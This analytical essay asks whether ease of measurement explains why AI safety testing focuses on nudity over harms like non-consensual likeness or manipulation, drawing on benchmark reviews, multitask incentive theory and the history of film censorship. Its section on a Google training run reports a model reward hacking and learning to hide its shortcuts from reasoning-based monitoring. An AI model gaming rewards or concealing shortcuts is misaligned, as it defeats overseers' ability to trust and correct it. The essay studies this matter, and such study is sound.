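# How measurability shaped which harms generative AI safety research prioritizes

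## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Their developers and outside researchers test them for harmful output, often by sending a fixed set of requests and counting the bad results. These tests cover some harms far more than others, and tests of image generators focus most on sexual content. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined eight open datasets containing 119,561 prompts, almost half of which came from a single collection of sexually explicit prompts. An obvious explanation is that nudity is easier to spot than manipulation or the misuse of someone's likeness. On this view, people test, study and regulate the harms they can easily detect ahead of those they cannot, even when the neglected harms do as much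 damage.

### One image, two cases

Suppose two image files match pixel for pixel, and both show the same woman naked. She posed for the first and agreed to its publication. Someone made the second by having an image editor remove her clothes from a holiday snapshot, and she never agreed to its publication.

*A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development* (2020) describes a nudity detector simple enough to work through by hand. The program looks for a face and counts the skin-coloured pixels. It labels the picture nude if the face accounts for less than 15% of the skin or, when it finds no face, if skin fills more than 38% of the frame. If the woman's picture has 400,000 skin pixels and 40,000 of them are in her face, the face accounts for 10% of the skin, so the program labels the picture nude in both cases. Modern detectors use much more than colour, but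 any program that looks only at pixels must give two identical files the same score.

The program can also make the opposite error. Someone fabricates a picture of the same woman, fully clothed, at a party she never attended. Her face has 40,000 skin pixels and her hands have 15,000, so the face makes up 73% of the skin and the program lets the picture through, though it may do her serious harm. Research by the organisation Chayn with Pakistani women, described in a Tech Policy Press article, found that sharing even non-explicit images without consent can harm the person shown.

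*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) defines non-consensual intimate imagery as intimate imagery of a real, identifiable adult that someone produces or shares without that person's consent. In *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles splits detection into determining whether an image shows a particular person and whether that person agreed to it. Face recognition might help identify the person, though Redmiles knows of almost no research on how well it works on generated images. It cannot determine whether the person agreed. In a public comment to Meta's Oversight Board, the Integrity Institute (2026) made the same complaint about Meta's rules, arguing that a general sexual-content approach cannot assess non-consent.

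Signs that an image was shared without consent can appear in the accompanying text, though not in the image itself. *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online* (2025) found Reddit posts whose text asked others to identify a stranger or said that the woman pictured did not know about the post. The researchers also trained a program to find such posts. The harm can therefore be detected, but this takes more work and requires looking beyond the image.

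### Terms

In this example, exposed skin is a *proxy*, something observable that people count in place of the harm itself. A *harm category* is a named class of harm, such as sexual content or manipulation, that people use to sort tests, rules or incidents. The names are imprecise. Bavalatti and colleagues found that dataset authors used "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "sexual content" interchangeably. The team had to re-sort every prompt under a single scheme before comparing the datasets.

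A *detector* is a program that labels an image or text as containing a given kind of content, and its *flag rate* is the share of items it marks as harmful. Flag rates are easy to misread. *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's moderation tool on 81 real scripts from popular American television series. The tool flagged 69% of them, including half of those rated TV-PG, a mild rating, and 71% of those rated TV-14. These were some of the most-watched shows in the country, so the figure reflects where OpenAI set its thresholds at least as much as any danger in the scripts. Many of the flags were for violence, so nudity may not dominate text moderation as it dominates the image datasets.

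A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. *Measurability* is how easily and consistently different people or programs can agree on whether a harm is present. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. The last term comes from psychology, where, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, researchers study things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits.

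A test can give consistent results without being valid. The skin-counting program returns the same answer every time but is close to worthless as a test for abuse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can reproduce its score while systematically under-covering its subject. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of their subject or none at all. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists checks for any test, including whether it covers its whole subject or "only an easily measurable subset". The measurability claim is, in effect, that AI safety testing as a whole fails this check because of what is easy to measure.

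### The claim in five steps

In a single sentence the claim is too easy to defend, since a supporter can always point to some neglected harm that also happens to be hard to measure. Broken into steps, it gives critics more to work with:

1. A harm, or something that often accompanies it, leaves a visible mark.
2. Somebody writes a rule or builds a detector for the mark.
3. Scores become comparable across systems and across years.
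4. Papers, budgets and rules follow the scores.
5. The list of scored harms comes to stand for safety.

Even nudity is harder to identify than the example suggests. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) points out that pornography has no definition that holds across individuals and cultures. Detectors that count skin pixels also make mistakes when lighting or skin colour varies. The argument would fail if independent raters agreed on nudity no more than they agree on hate speech or manipulation.

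Rules that target the mark are easy to find. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents a program for screening images, defines its category "Sexy" through a long list of visible details, including micro bikinis, hands covering nipples, close-ups of the groin and a bust photographed from above. No entry concerns whether the person agreed to the picture. American obscenity law instead depends on community standards, patent offensiveness and the lack of serious artistic or other value, which Mai and colleagues describe as a contextual judgment and not a property of the image. If the measurability claim is right, lists of body parts will replace contextual rules like these wherever someone has to sort a great many items quickly.

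*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest evidence on comparability. It reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass and fail rates. Most use predefined prompts that Yu and colleagues describe as "optimized for ease of measurement". Such scores are easy to compare in a table, but it is doubtful that they mean the same thing. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score need not halve anyone's exposure to harm. It may be enough for the claim that people treat the scores as comparable.

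The claim depends mostly on the link from scores to papers, budgets and rules, which is also the hardest link to establish. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks test only risks that their makers had defined in advance. That fits the claim, but it would also be true if researchers had sensibly begun with the dangers they understood. Better evidence would be a harm that became easy to detect, did not otherwise change, and then attracted more research. A harm that drew money and regulation for years before anyone could score it would count against the claim.

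The evidence for the final step is how people read the results. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) measures a model's safety as the percentage of unsafe outputs across defined harms, and illustrates this with three: sexually explicit, violent and hateful content. Because the three are illustrations, the paper shows only how a short list can enter a definition of safety. HELM Safety, a test suite for language models, is a better example. It averages five benchmarks into one number, which people commonly read as a measurement of model safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). This step would fail if authors and readers treated a score as covering only what the test measured. Some authors do try to make that scope clear, and Yu and colleagues counted 72 benchmarks out of 210 that document their own blind spots.

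### Rival explanations

Sexual content may appear so often in the tests simply because users often ask for it. Yu and colleagues cite figures from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, in which sexual content made up 5.93% of queries, against 0.79% for violence and extremism, 0.14% for hate and toxicity, and 0.05% for self-harm. A tester who followed demand alone would put sexual content first, however easy or hard it was to detect. Only harms that are common but hard to detect, or rare but easy to detect, can distinguish the two explanations. If testing effort tracks frequency even among harms that are hard to detect, prevalence is the better explanation.

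Severity might also explain the pattern, if testers concentrate on the worst harms and those happen to be measurable. But only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Researchers who chose harms by severity would presumably grade it more often, although they may have considered it only when choosing the category. Child sexual abuse material is a clearer case, because hardly anyone disputes its severity. Researchers who test whether a model can produce it risk committing an offence if the model does. The United States has no exemption for such testing, and the one that England and Wales enacted in 2026 is not yet in operation. Mai and colleagues cite these legal barriers as one reason the area has been studied less than other parts of online safety. Here a very severe harm gets less research partly because measuring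 it is legally risky, as the measurability claim would predict.

That example also shows how law can get in the way of measurement. More often, people cite law as the reason for testing. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, attribute chatbots' guardrails on sensitive subjects to liability as well as safety. The dates of new statutes help to isolate this influence. If effort jumps when a law takes effect, but detectors are no better than the year before, the jump can be attributed to the law. Recent statutes are especially useful for this test because they define the offence by lack of consent. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute non-consensual intimate imagery and obliges platforms to act on valid removal requests within 48 hours. England and Wales have also criminalised creating such imagery. If law were the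 main influence, tests of image generators should now be shifting from nudity towards identity and consent. Mai and colleagues call the technical research that these laws need "sparse", though the laws are new and research may catch up.

For commercial reasons, a company may police sexual content to keep customers or permit it to win them. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced more freedom for adult users after three years in which the company had largely banned mature content. Erotica had not become any harder to detect in that time. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan had been postponed repeatedly and had no launch date by September 2026. However, permitting erotica does not imply less testing, because a company that sells it to adults needs better detectors to keep it from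 children. Testing that rose and fell with the revenue at stake, while the cost of detection stayed constant, would favour the commercial explanation.

Shame about sex and the body may also explain why researchers test for nudity. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists who use these tools, concludes that moderation in OpenAI's GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 upholds "conservative notions of 'safety'", and urges developers to build moderation around consent. The *SafeVision* definitions give this some support because they cover deep kissing between cartoon characters, and ease of detection hardly explains why anyone would want to detect that. Two comparisons could separate the effect of moral convention from that of measurability. One is between societies with the same detectors but different attitudes to the body. The other is between nudity and something just as visible that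 embarrasses nobody, such as cigarettes. If ease of detection determines what researchers test for, we would expect tests for cigarettes too.

A last explanation is that the heavily tested harms are the easily measured ones because institutions build detectors for what they already care about. Child abuse imagery is a good example. As *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) explains, any sexually explicit depiction of a minor is illegal, so programs can match pictures against law-enforcement databases of known material. There is no ready-made equivalent for adults, because the images do not record consent. Police and lawmakers had to care about the abuse of children before they compiled the databases, and companies still build new tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detector in November 2026. Somebody had to make nudity measurable,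 too. *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (2025) examined 153 computer science papers and found that researchers regularly collected nude pictures without the subjects' consent, so in building detectors for nudity they sometimes committed the harm that nudity is a proxy for.

The order of events should show whether measurability drew attention to a harm or attention led to its measurement. The measurability claim requires cases in which detection came first, or became easy for some unrelated reason, and attention followed, while the reverse explanation requires attention to come first every time. A middle position, which may be the most plausible, is that concern about a harm leads researchers to build a detector, which then keeps attention on that harm after the original concern has faded.

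### Comparisons with film and broadcasting

Most AI safety benchmarks are only a few years old, so there has been little time to observe such a sequence. Film and broadcasting have decades of rules on record, and people in the AI industry already refer to them. In the remarks that Fortune reported, Altman likened the planned limits on ChatGPT to those on R-rated movies. Meta described Instagram's teen accounts as "guided by" the PG-13 film rating, and *Meta's 'PG-13' teen accounts not guided by movie ratings* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) reported that Meta said the same of its AI chatbots. The film industry's trade body sent a letter telling Meta to dissociate both the accounts and the AI tools from its ratings, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Motion Picture Association tells Meta to stop using PG-13*. The dispute was resolved in March 2026, according to the Motion Picture Association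 (2026).

Several writers have made comparisons of this kind. The title of Isackson (2026), *Is Anthropic Drafting AI's "Hays Code?" — Part 1*, links Hollywood's old code to the company that makes the chatbot Claude. *Applying Standards to Advance Upstream & Downstream Ethics in Large Language Models* (2023) draws on the codes of journalism and publishing. Mahomed and colleagues come closest to a test, since they compare a detector's output with the television ratings of the same shows, but they study the censorship of drama, not why detectors are built for some harms and not others. *Moral Regulation and Cultural Production* is a separate economic study of the Hays Code as moral regulation. The idea that film codes, broadcast rules and AI benchmarks share a bias towards whatever is easiest to detect is therefore an interpretation based on literatures that developed largely separately.

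## Theories of how measurement redirects effort

Long before anyone tested an image generator, economists and sociologists studied what happens when an organisation can count only part of its work. Economists have mostly looked at what people gain from a good score, while sociologists have asked why institutions want scores and how giving something a number or category affects it.

### The multitask model

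*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought the payments would make teachers work harder, while critics thought teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both could be right, because the payments affect how much teachers work and what they work on.

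In the model, a *principal*, such as an employer or a funder, pays an *agent* who divides effort between two tasks, putting t₁ into one that the principal can measure and t₂ into one that the principal cannot. The principal sees a score equal to t₁ plus random noise, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each point. Effort is burdensome, so the agent works on each task until the reward for a little more effort no longer exceeds the added burden.

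An invented version with simple numbers shows what follows. Suppose the agent finds the work satisfying, so that each unit of effort on either task is worth 6 to the agent even without a bonus. Suppose also that effort costs ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁t₂. The number c describes how the tasks interact: if it is positive, more work on one makes work on the other more costly. Setting reward equal to cost at the margin gives one equation for each task:

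α + 6 = t₁ + c·t₂

6 = t₂ + c·t₁

If c is ½, the solution is t₁ = 4 + (4/3)α and t₂ = 4 − (2/3)α. With no bonus, the agent puts 4 units of effort into each task. A bonus of 3 changes the split to 8 and 2, and a bonus of 6 changes it to 12 and 0. Total effort rises from 8 to 10 to 12, so anyone who looked only at the scores or at total effort would think the bonus had worked.

How large should the bonus be? Most people dislike pay that depends on luck, so a principal who ties pay to a noisy score has to compensate the agent for the risk. Write r for the agent's dislike of risk and σ² for the variance of the noise. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. For this cost function, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula reduces to:

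α = (B₁ − c·B₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − c²))

Noise increases the denominator, which lowers the bonus. Suppose two tasks do not interact (c = 0), each has its own score, and r and the value of effort both equal 1. A task whose score has a noise variance of 0.25 earns a bonus of 0.8, while an equally valuable task with a variance of 4 earns 0.2, a fourfold difference due only to noise.

The numerator can also shrink the bonus because it subtracts what the principal loses when the agent neglects the unmeasured task. If that task is twice as valuable as the measured one and c is ½, the best bonus is zero, even if the score is perfectly accurate.

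Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on a stricter case, where the agent cares only about total effort and will shift it freely between tasks. Any positive bonus then draws all effort to the measured task. In one example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, a fixed wage is better than any bonus for speed. This result assumes that the builder will do some work willingly, which is probably truer of researchers than of most workers.

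### When the tasks do not compete

This redirection depends entirely on the assumption that the tasks compete. When c is zero in the invented example, the agent puts 6 units into the unmeasured task regardless of the bonus. When c is −½, each task makes the other easier, and a bonus of 3 on the measured task raises effort on the unmeasured one from 12 to 14.

Safety research probably includes both kinds of relationship. A team that has written software to test an image generator for nudity with thousands of prompts can reuse it to test whether the generator will depict real people, so the work on nudity makes the work on likeness easier. But an annotator who spends an afternoon labelling nudity cannot spend that afternoon reading conversations for signs of manipulation.

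Measurement can also increase the total amount of effort. A benchmark with a clear score may attract computer scientists who would otherwise not have worked on safety. Measurable harms would then take up a larger share of the literature, even though nobody had stopped working on the others. Counts of papers or benchmarks by topic usually show shares, which cannot distinguish this growth from displacement. Stronger evidence of displacement would be an absolute decline in work on hard-to-measure harms, or individual researchers changing subject after a convenient benchmark appeared.

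Holmstrom and Milgrom support their model with evidence from how firms write contracts. Anderson and Schmittlein had found that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees pay royalties of at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Firms thus behave as if they expect workers to neglect unmeasured tasks in favor of measured ones, but this evidence is indirect because neither case shows workers doing so.

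Safety research also has no obvious principal. The principal in the model knows what both tasks are worth and can reduce the bonus if it does damage. A safety researcher answers to an employer, a funder and conference reviewers, and perhaps indirectly to a regulator. If the funder stops rewarding benchmark scores, the reviewers may keep rewarding them. A single laboratory has more control and could follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's suggestion to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. For example, a company could judge one team by its detector scores and pay another a fixed salary to study manipulation.

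The model's main weakness for the measurability claim is that it takes measurement quality as given. It can explain why researchers work on nudity once good nudity detectors exist, but not why anyone built the detectors. It is therefore compatible with the reverse explanation, that institutions learn to measure what they already care about.

### What a poor detector costs a researcher

In practice, the noise in the model corresponds to the number of outputs a researcher must collect to show that a safety measure works. In a hypothetical example, two researchers each develop a fix that halves the rate of a harm, from 10% of a model's outputs to 5%, but they study different harms and use different detectors.

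The accurate detector has a *sensitivity* of 98%, meaning that it flags 98% of harmful outputs, and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of harmless ones. This is generous even for nudity, where real detectors can stumble over lighting and skin colour. The weak detector has a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 90%. If p is the true rate of harm, the flag rate is:

flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

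Before the fix, the accurate detector correctly flags 9.8% of outputs (0.98 × 10%) and wrongly flags 0.9% (0.01 × 90%), for a total of 10.7%. After the fix, it flags 5.85%. The weak detector's flag rate falls from 14.5% to 12.25%. The harm has halved in both cases, but flags fall by 45% for the researcher using the accurate detector and by 16% for the one using the weak detector.

Each researcher now has to show that the fall is more than chance. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The usual approximation for the number of outputs needed in each arm, before and after the fix, is:

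n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

f₁ and f₂ are the flag rates before and after, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The accurate detector requires about 500 outputs per arm and the weak one about 3,600. Most of the difference arises because the formula divides by the square of the visible effect, which the weak detector shrinks from 4.85 percentage points to 2.25.

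| | Accurate detector | Weak detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 98% and 99% | 55% and 90% |
| Flag rate before the fix | 10.7% | 14.5% |
| Flag rate after the fix | 5.85% | 12.25% |
| Outputs needed per arm | about 500 | about 3,600 |
| Chance of detecting the fix with 500 per arm | 80% | 18% |

A doctoral student limited to 500 outputs per arm has a good chance of a publishable result on nudity and a poor chance on a harm that is harder to detect, even if the ideas are equally good. A better idea does not fully make up for this, because showing that a method *eliminated* the hard-to-detect harm would still take about 830 outputs per arm, more than showing that a method cut nudity by half. The student could therefore choose nudity even if nobody offered a bonus for it or considered it the worse harm.

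How much this matters depends on the time and money each output requires. If a program generates and scores the images, a few thousand more may add very little time or expense, and the sevenfold gap is a minor problem. If a person must spend two minutes judging each image, the accurate method takes about 33 hours of work and the weak one about 240. The difference in hours would be larger still for manipulation, where a single observation may be a long conversation with a human volunteer.

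Larger samples also don't solve a worse problem, which is that a change in false alarms can look like a change in the harm. Suppose a fix does nothing about the hard-to-detect harm but changes the style of the harmless outputs, so that the weak detector's specificity rises from 90% to 92.5%. The flag rate would drop from 14.5% to 12.25%, the same drop as if the harm had halved. A change in false alarms could not lower the accurate detector's flag rate as far as halving the harm would, because its correct flags alone come to 9.8% of outputs while the harm stays at its original level. A researcher who knew the weak detector's error rates in each arm could correct for them, but finding those rates requires a set of outputs on which people already agree, and people lack that agreement for a harm with low measurability.

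### Why institutions want numbers

The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), was more interested in officials who want protection than in people who want a result, like the student in this example. He argued that experts whom everyone trusts have less need to show their calculations, but that institutions turn to strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust them, because a rule seems to leave little room for favouritism. The American Army Corps of Engineers, for example, made its cost-benefit analysis more formal as rival agencies and other opponents challenged its projects.

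Applied to AI, Porter's argument suggests that companies will publish more scores after a scandal, and will prefer scores that need little judgement even when an expert's opinion would be more informative. "Our model produced nudity in 0.3% of tests" is easier to defend before a hostile committee than "our reviewers think it treats people with respect". If published scores multiply after public attacks while detectors and researchers' rewards stay the same, Porter's argument explains the increase better than the multitask model does. Suspicion explains why a company wants some number, but not why it chooses to count nudity, and ease of measurement is only one possible reason for that choice.

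Once an institution has numbers, people start to compare them. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as comparing different things by a common metric, and treats it as a form of power as well as a technique. The foreword *What Numbers Do* describes one effect, that difference is "in degrees, not kind."

Reporting harms as a percentage of unsafe outputs puts different kinds of harm on one scale. Suppose one chatbot scores 99% on a sexual-content test and 61% on a manipulation test, while another scores 80% on both. Their averages are equal, but parents and election officials would have different reasons to worry about them. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into a single score, so a high result on one can likewise offset a low result on another. On this account, the average will leave out harms that can't be expressed as a percentage, such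 as a slow loss of trust in photographs, which has no obvious unit to count as "unsafe".

Commensuration can also help a neglected harm. A manager is more likely to notice manipulation if its bad score appears next to a good score for nudity. Espeland and Stevens also discuss the political stakes of calling something incommensurable. Campaigners might reasonably refuse to reduce consent to a percentage, but consent may then be left out of the table of scores.

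People have to define a category before they can count the cases in it. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied such decisions in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), using examples that include the international classification of diseases and racial classification under apartheid. They showed how people stop noticing that someone chose the categories once these are built into forms and databases. Cases that don't fit a category are recorded as "other" or not at all. In a review of research on standards, Timmermans and Epstein (2010) describe a related ambition to make the world equivalent across cultures, time and geography. Building a benchmark of nude images involves the same ambition, since it means applying one label to pictures that different societies would judge differently.

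This implies that safety research would be slow to change which harms it studies. If a dataset has a field for "sexual content" and none for "made without consent", later studies that reuse it will count the first and miss the second, whatever the researchers think is important. That could happen even without bonuses, hostile critics or a numerical score. It would also make early lists of harms unusually influential. Changing the categories would test this theory. If researchers added consent to a widely used list and new work on consent followed, with no better detector available, the new category would explain much of the change.

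These theories make different predictions about what would happen if someone released a cheap, accurate test for manipulation. In the multitask model, researchers would quickly shift effort to it, so long as employers and reviewers rewarded the scores. Porter would expect companies to adopt it mainly if critics were already accusing them of manipulation. Bowker and Star's work suggests a slower change, because existing databases and reporting forms would have no place to record the results. The claim that measurability shaped research priorities requires something close to the first outcome. It would be weakened if the test went unused until there was a scandal or a new statute.

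### Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

The psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with damage to the measure itself, rather than the neglect of unmeasured things discussed so far. In 1976, in a passage reprinted in *Campbell's Law*, he held that the more people use a number for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort whatever it is supposed to monitor.

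Several of Campbell's examples involve payment or promotion. Contractors in Texarkana, whose pay depended on test gains, taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Soviet factories made their heaviest products, such as very large nails, when targets were set by weight, and very small ones when targets were set by number.

The closest parallel to the measurability claim is the American "body count" in Vietnam. Earlier estimates of enemy casualties had been impossible to verify and too high to believe. Officials replaced them with a count of bodies left on the battlefield because somebody could check it, even though they knew it might miss many deaths. Commanders then used the count to judge individual units. This distorted effort, because having bodies to count became a military goal in itself. But the army already cared about enemy casualties, so measurability only determined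 which proxy it used, a smaller role than determining what it cared about.

Campbell thought that some measures could remain reliable. Achievement tests could be useful under ordinary teaching, and the census and the cost-of-living index seemed relatively resistant to distortion. Many people, including Campbell, hoped that combining several imperfect indicators would help, although V. Ridgway, an earlier writer on performance measures, doubted it.

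The economist Charles Goodhart had made a similar point in 1975 about British monetary policy. Goodhart's law, in its original form, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Central bankers had noticed that certain measures of money moved with the wider economy. When they tried to steer the economy through those measures, the relationship weakened. This can happen even if nobody cheats, because people adjust to the new policy.

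Exposed skin may be a fair proxy for image abuse until developers act on it. Once they block nude images, people who want to humiliate someone can switch to clothed but degrading ones, so the share of images flagged falls faster than the abuse does. Goodhart's law predicts this problem within a single harm category, while the multitask model concerns effort that moves between categories. A field could have either problem without the other. Researchers might measure nudity honestly and well but ignore manipulation, or they might test for every known harm but tune their systems to each test.

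### A training run at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail a proxy diverging from its target during AI training. It covers a run in which the training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed the run to estimate the effect of such training, and looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut to a good grade without properly doing the task.

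Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's figures. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model still mentioned most of them, but anyone who judged the run by the wording alone would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour probably got worse.

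In a similar run for comparison, after Google hid the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline, though the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

The case is strong evidence for Goodhart's law but much weaker evidence about institutions. Training automatically adjusts a model towards whatever earns reward, whereas researchers can notice that a score has become misleading, argue about it and refuse to use it. Researchers also have careers, employers and moral convictions, which are the subject of the rival explanations. The model in Google's run learned to leave something out of its account of one kind of misconduct. It did not choose between two harms, so the run cannot show whether people who can easily detect nudity will spend less time on manipulation.

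## The record of American film codes and ratings

Since 1927 the American film industry has had written rules about what films may show and has employed people to apply them. Some of the rules concern things anyone can see or hear, such as a bare breast or a swear word. Others depend on what a film means, such as whether it makes crime attractive. If ease of detection determines what people regulate, rules about sights and sounds should appear first, last longest and gradually displace rules about meaning.

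### The list of 1927

The film industry wrote its own content rules to avoid government censorship. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that films were a business without free-speech protection, which left states and cities free to censor them. In 1922, 22 state legislatures considered censorship bills, according to Digital History's *Film Censorship*. That year the studios founded a trade association under Will Hays, a former postmaster general, which later became the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA). According to *G is for Golden* (2018), the MPAA's history of its ratings, Pennsylvania's board objected even to references to pregnancy, because children in the audience believed in the stork, and New York's board cut a shot of a chimpanzee having its diaper changed.

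Hays's association published a list called the "Don'ts and Be Carefuls" in 1927. According to Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, a committee under the MGM producer Irving Thalberg compiled it from the cuts that state and foreign censors were already making. Eleven subjects were banned however a film treated them, and 26 others needed special care. Most of the eleven are easy to recognise, including nudity "in fact or in silhouette", childbirth, drug trafficking and certain swear words. Three require interpretation: "any inference of sex perversion", ridicule of the clergy, and "willful offense" to a nation, race or creed.

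Guns, surgical operations, the American flag and a couple in bed are as easy to spot as a naked body, yet producers only had to handle them carefully. Visibility therefore does not explain why a subject was on one list and not the other.

The censors' methods may have mattered more. A board could cut or ban a film but not rewrite it, so it could easily remove a shot it objected to but needed drastic action to deal with an objectionable plot. A list compiled from such cuts would favour moments that were easy to remove. Sound then made cuts more damaging, because cutting an early sound print put the picture and dialogue out of sync. More than 60% of domestic sales came from places with censors, so producers wanted firmer guidance before filming.

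### The Production Code of 1930

The people who drafted the new guidance disagreed about what films do to audiences. Thalberg thought that critics exaggerated the moral influence of films and that films existed only to entertain. Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest whom the Catholic publisher Martin Quigley had recruited, thought films could improve mankind or degrade it. The Production Code, often called the Hays Code, was a compromise between them.

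David Hayes's *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)* reproduces the text with its dated amendments. It begins with three general principles, which are mostly Lord's. No picture should "lower the moral standards of those who see it", films should present "correct standards of life", and none should ridicule the law or create sympathy for breaking it. Twelve sections of "particular applications" follow. Rules that a reviewer could apply by looking or listening appear alongside rules that required judgement:

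| Subject | Could apply by looking or listening | Needed judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | "Complete nudity is never permitted" | No "indecent or undue exposure" |
| Sex | No scenes of actual childbirth | No "excessive and lustful kissing" |
| Crime | No machine guns in criminals' hands (from 1938) | No sympathy for the crime |
| Language | A list of forbidden words (from 1939) | No obscenity "by suggestion" |
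| Religion | No equivalent | No ridicule of any faith |

Lord also explained why sex needed more care than murder. His "Reasons", which the association left out of the version it published in March 1930, divide sins into those that repel an audience and those that attract it. In his view, murder, cruelty and lying repel, so they need "less care in treatment", though he worried that too many murders would harden young viewers. Sexual sins attract, as do banditry and revenge. The psychology is debatable, but the argument is about harm, and it favours strictness about sex regardless of how easy sex is to detect.

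For a while, amendments to the Code made it more specific. In 1938, amid concern about the number of crime films, the association barred films from showing criminals displaying machine guns and from using the sound of those guns off screen. In 1939 it listed dozens of unacceptable expressions, including "cripes", "nerts" and "hold your hat". Applying the list still took some judgement. "Nuts" was acceptable if it meant crazy, and "damn" was acceptable in a suitable historical or literary setting. The exception for "damn" took effect weeks before *Gone with the Wind* opened.

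The trend ended in 1956, when the association reduced the list of vulgar words to seven examples and added a section against "excessive and inhuman acts of cruelty and brutality". Reviewers now had to decide, without a number or list, when violence became "detailed and protracted".

Popular accounts make the Code sound more mechanical than it was. The MPAA's own history lists restrictions from various versions, including a three-second limit on kisses and a requirement that lovers in a love scene keep at least one foot on the floor. Neither rule appears in the text David Hayes reproduces, which covers the versions from 1930 to 1961. The MPAA also lists a ban on depicting childbirth as painful, whereas the text bans all scenes of actual childbirth. According to Maltby, married couples in Hollywood films slept in single beds because British censors required it.

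Reviewers may still have used rules of thumb such as a three-second limit on kisses. The MPAA says Alfred Hitchcock got around that limit in *Notorious* by having Cary Grant and Ingrid Bergman alternate kisses with dialogue for more than two minutes. If reviewers did time kisses, they had replaced "lustful" with something they could measure, as the measurability claim predicts. But this often-repeated anecdote is weak evidence of how the reviewers worked.

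### Enforcement before and after 1934

Jason Joy, who first administered the Code, could advise studios but had little power to compel them. Even so, visible offences were fairly easy to deal with. In April 1931, a year after the Code appeared, Lord reported that the single scenes, words and actions that had caused most concern in 1930 had been "dealt with". He now complained that films discussed divorce, free love and the double standard, subjects he considered dangerous "no matter how delicate or clean the treatment".

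In September 1932 Joy warned that 24 of the 111 pictures in production, including many of the most prominent, dealt with illicit sex. Their plots followed the letter of the Code but violated its spirit. Gerard Donnelly, writing in the Jesuit weekly *America*, conceded that *Possessed* and *Back Street* contained no objectionable line or suggestive scene, but called them "among the most vicious of the past season".

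This sequence fits only part of the measurability claim. Reviewers controlled visible offences before they controlled themes, but once those offences were scarcer, critics shifted their attention to something much harder to police.

The critics also got much of what they wanted. Joseph Breen, a Catholic publicist working for Hays, secretly helped to plan a national campaign by the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to avoid indecent films. A boycott in Philadelphia reportedly cut cinema receipts by 40%. In the summer of 1934 the studios agreed to release nothing without a certificate from a new Production Code Administration, headed by Breen. The agreement included a $25,000 fine, which Maltby says the association never tried to collect. Breen judged whole stories, whereas his predecessor, James Wingate, had in Maltby's account concentrated too much on details to cut and too little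 on the themes that worried Catholics.

Breen's office wrote 26,808 opinions interpreting the Code between 1934 and 1938, according to filmindia (1940). Reviewers spent much of their time bargaining over plots, making sure that the guilty suffered and that sympathetic characters turned out to be innocent, even though a workload of about 100 opinions a week might have pushed them towards quick checks. In 1935 they made Paramount remove a shot of rain falling on a door from *The Devil Is a Woman* because in context it signified prostitution, which a list of forbidden images would not have caught.

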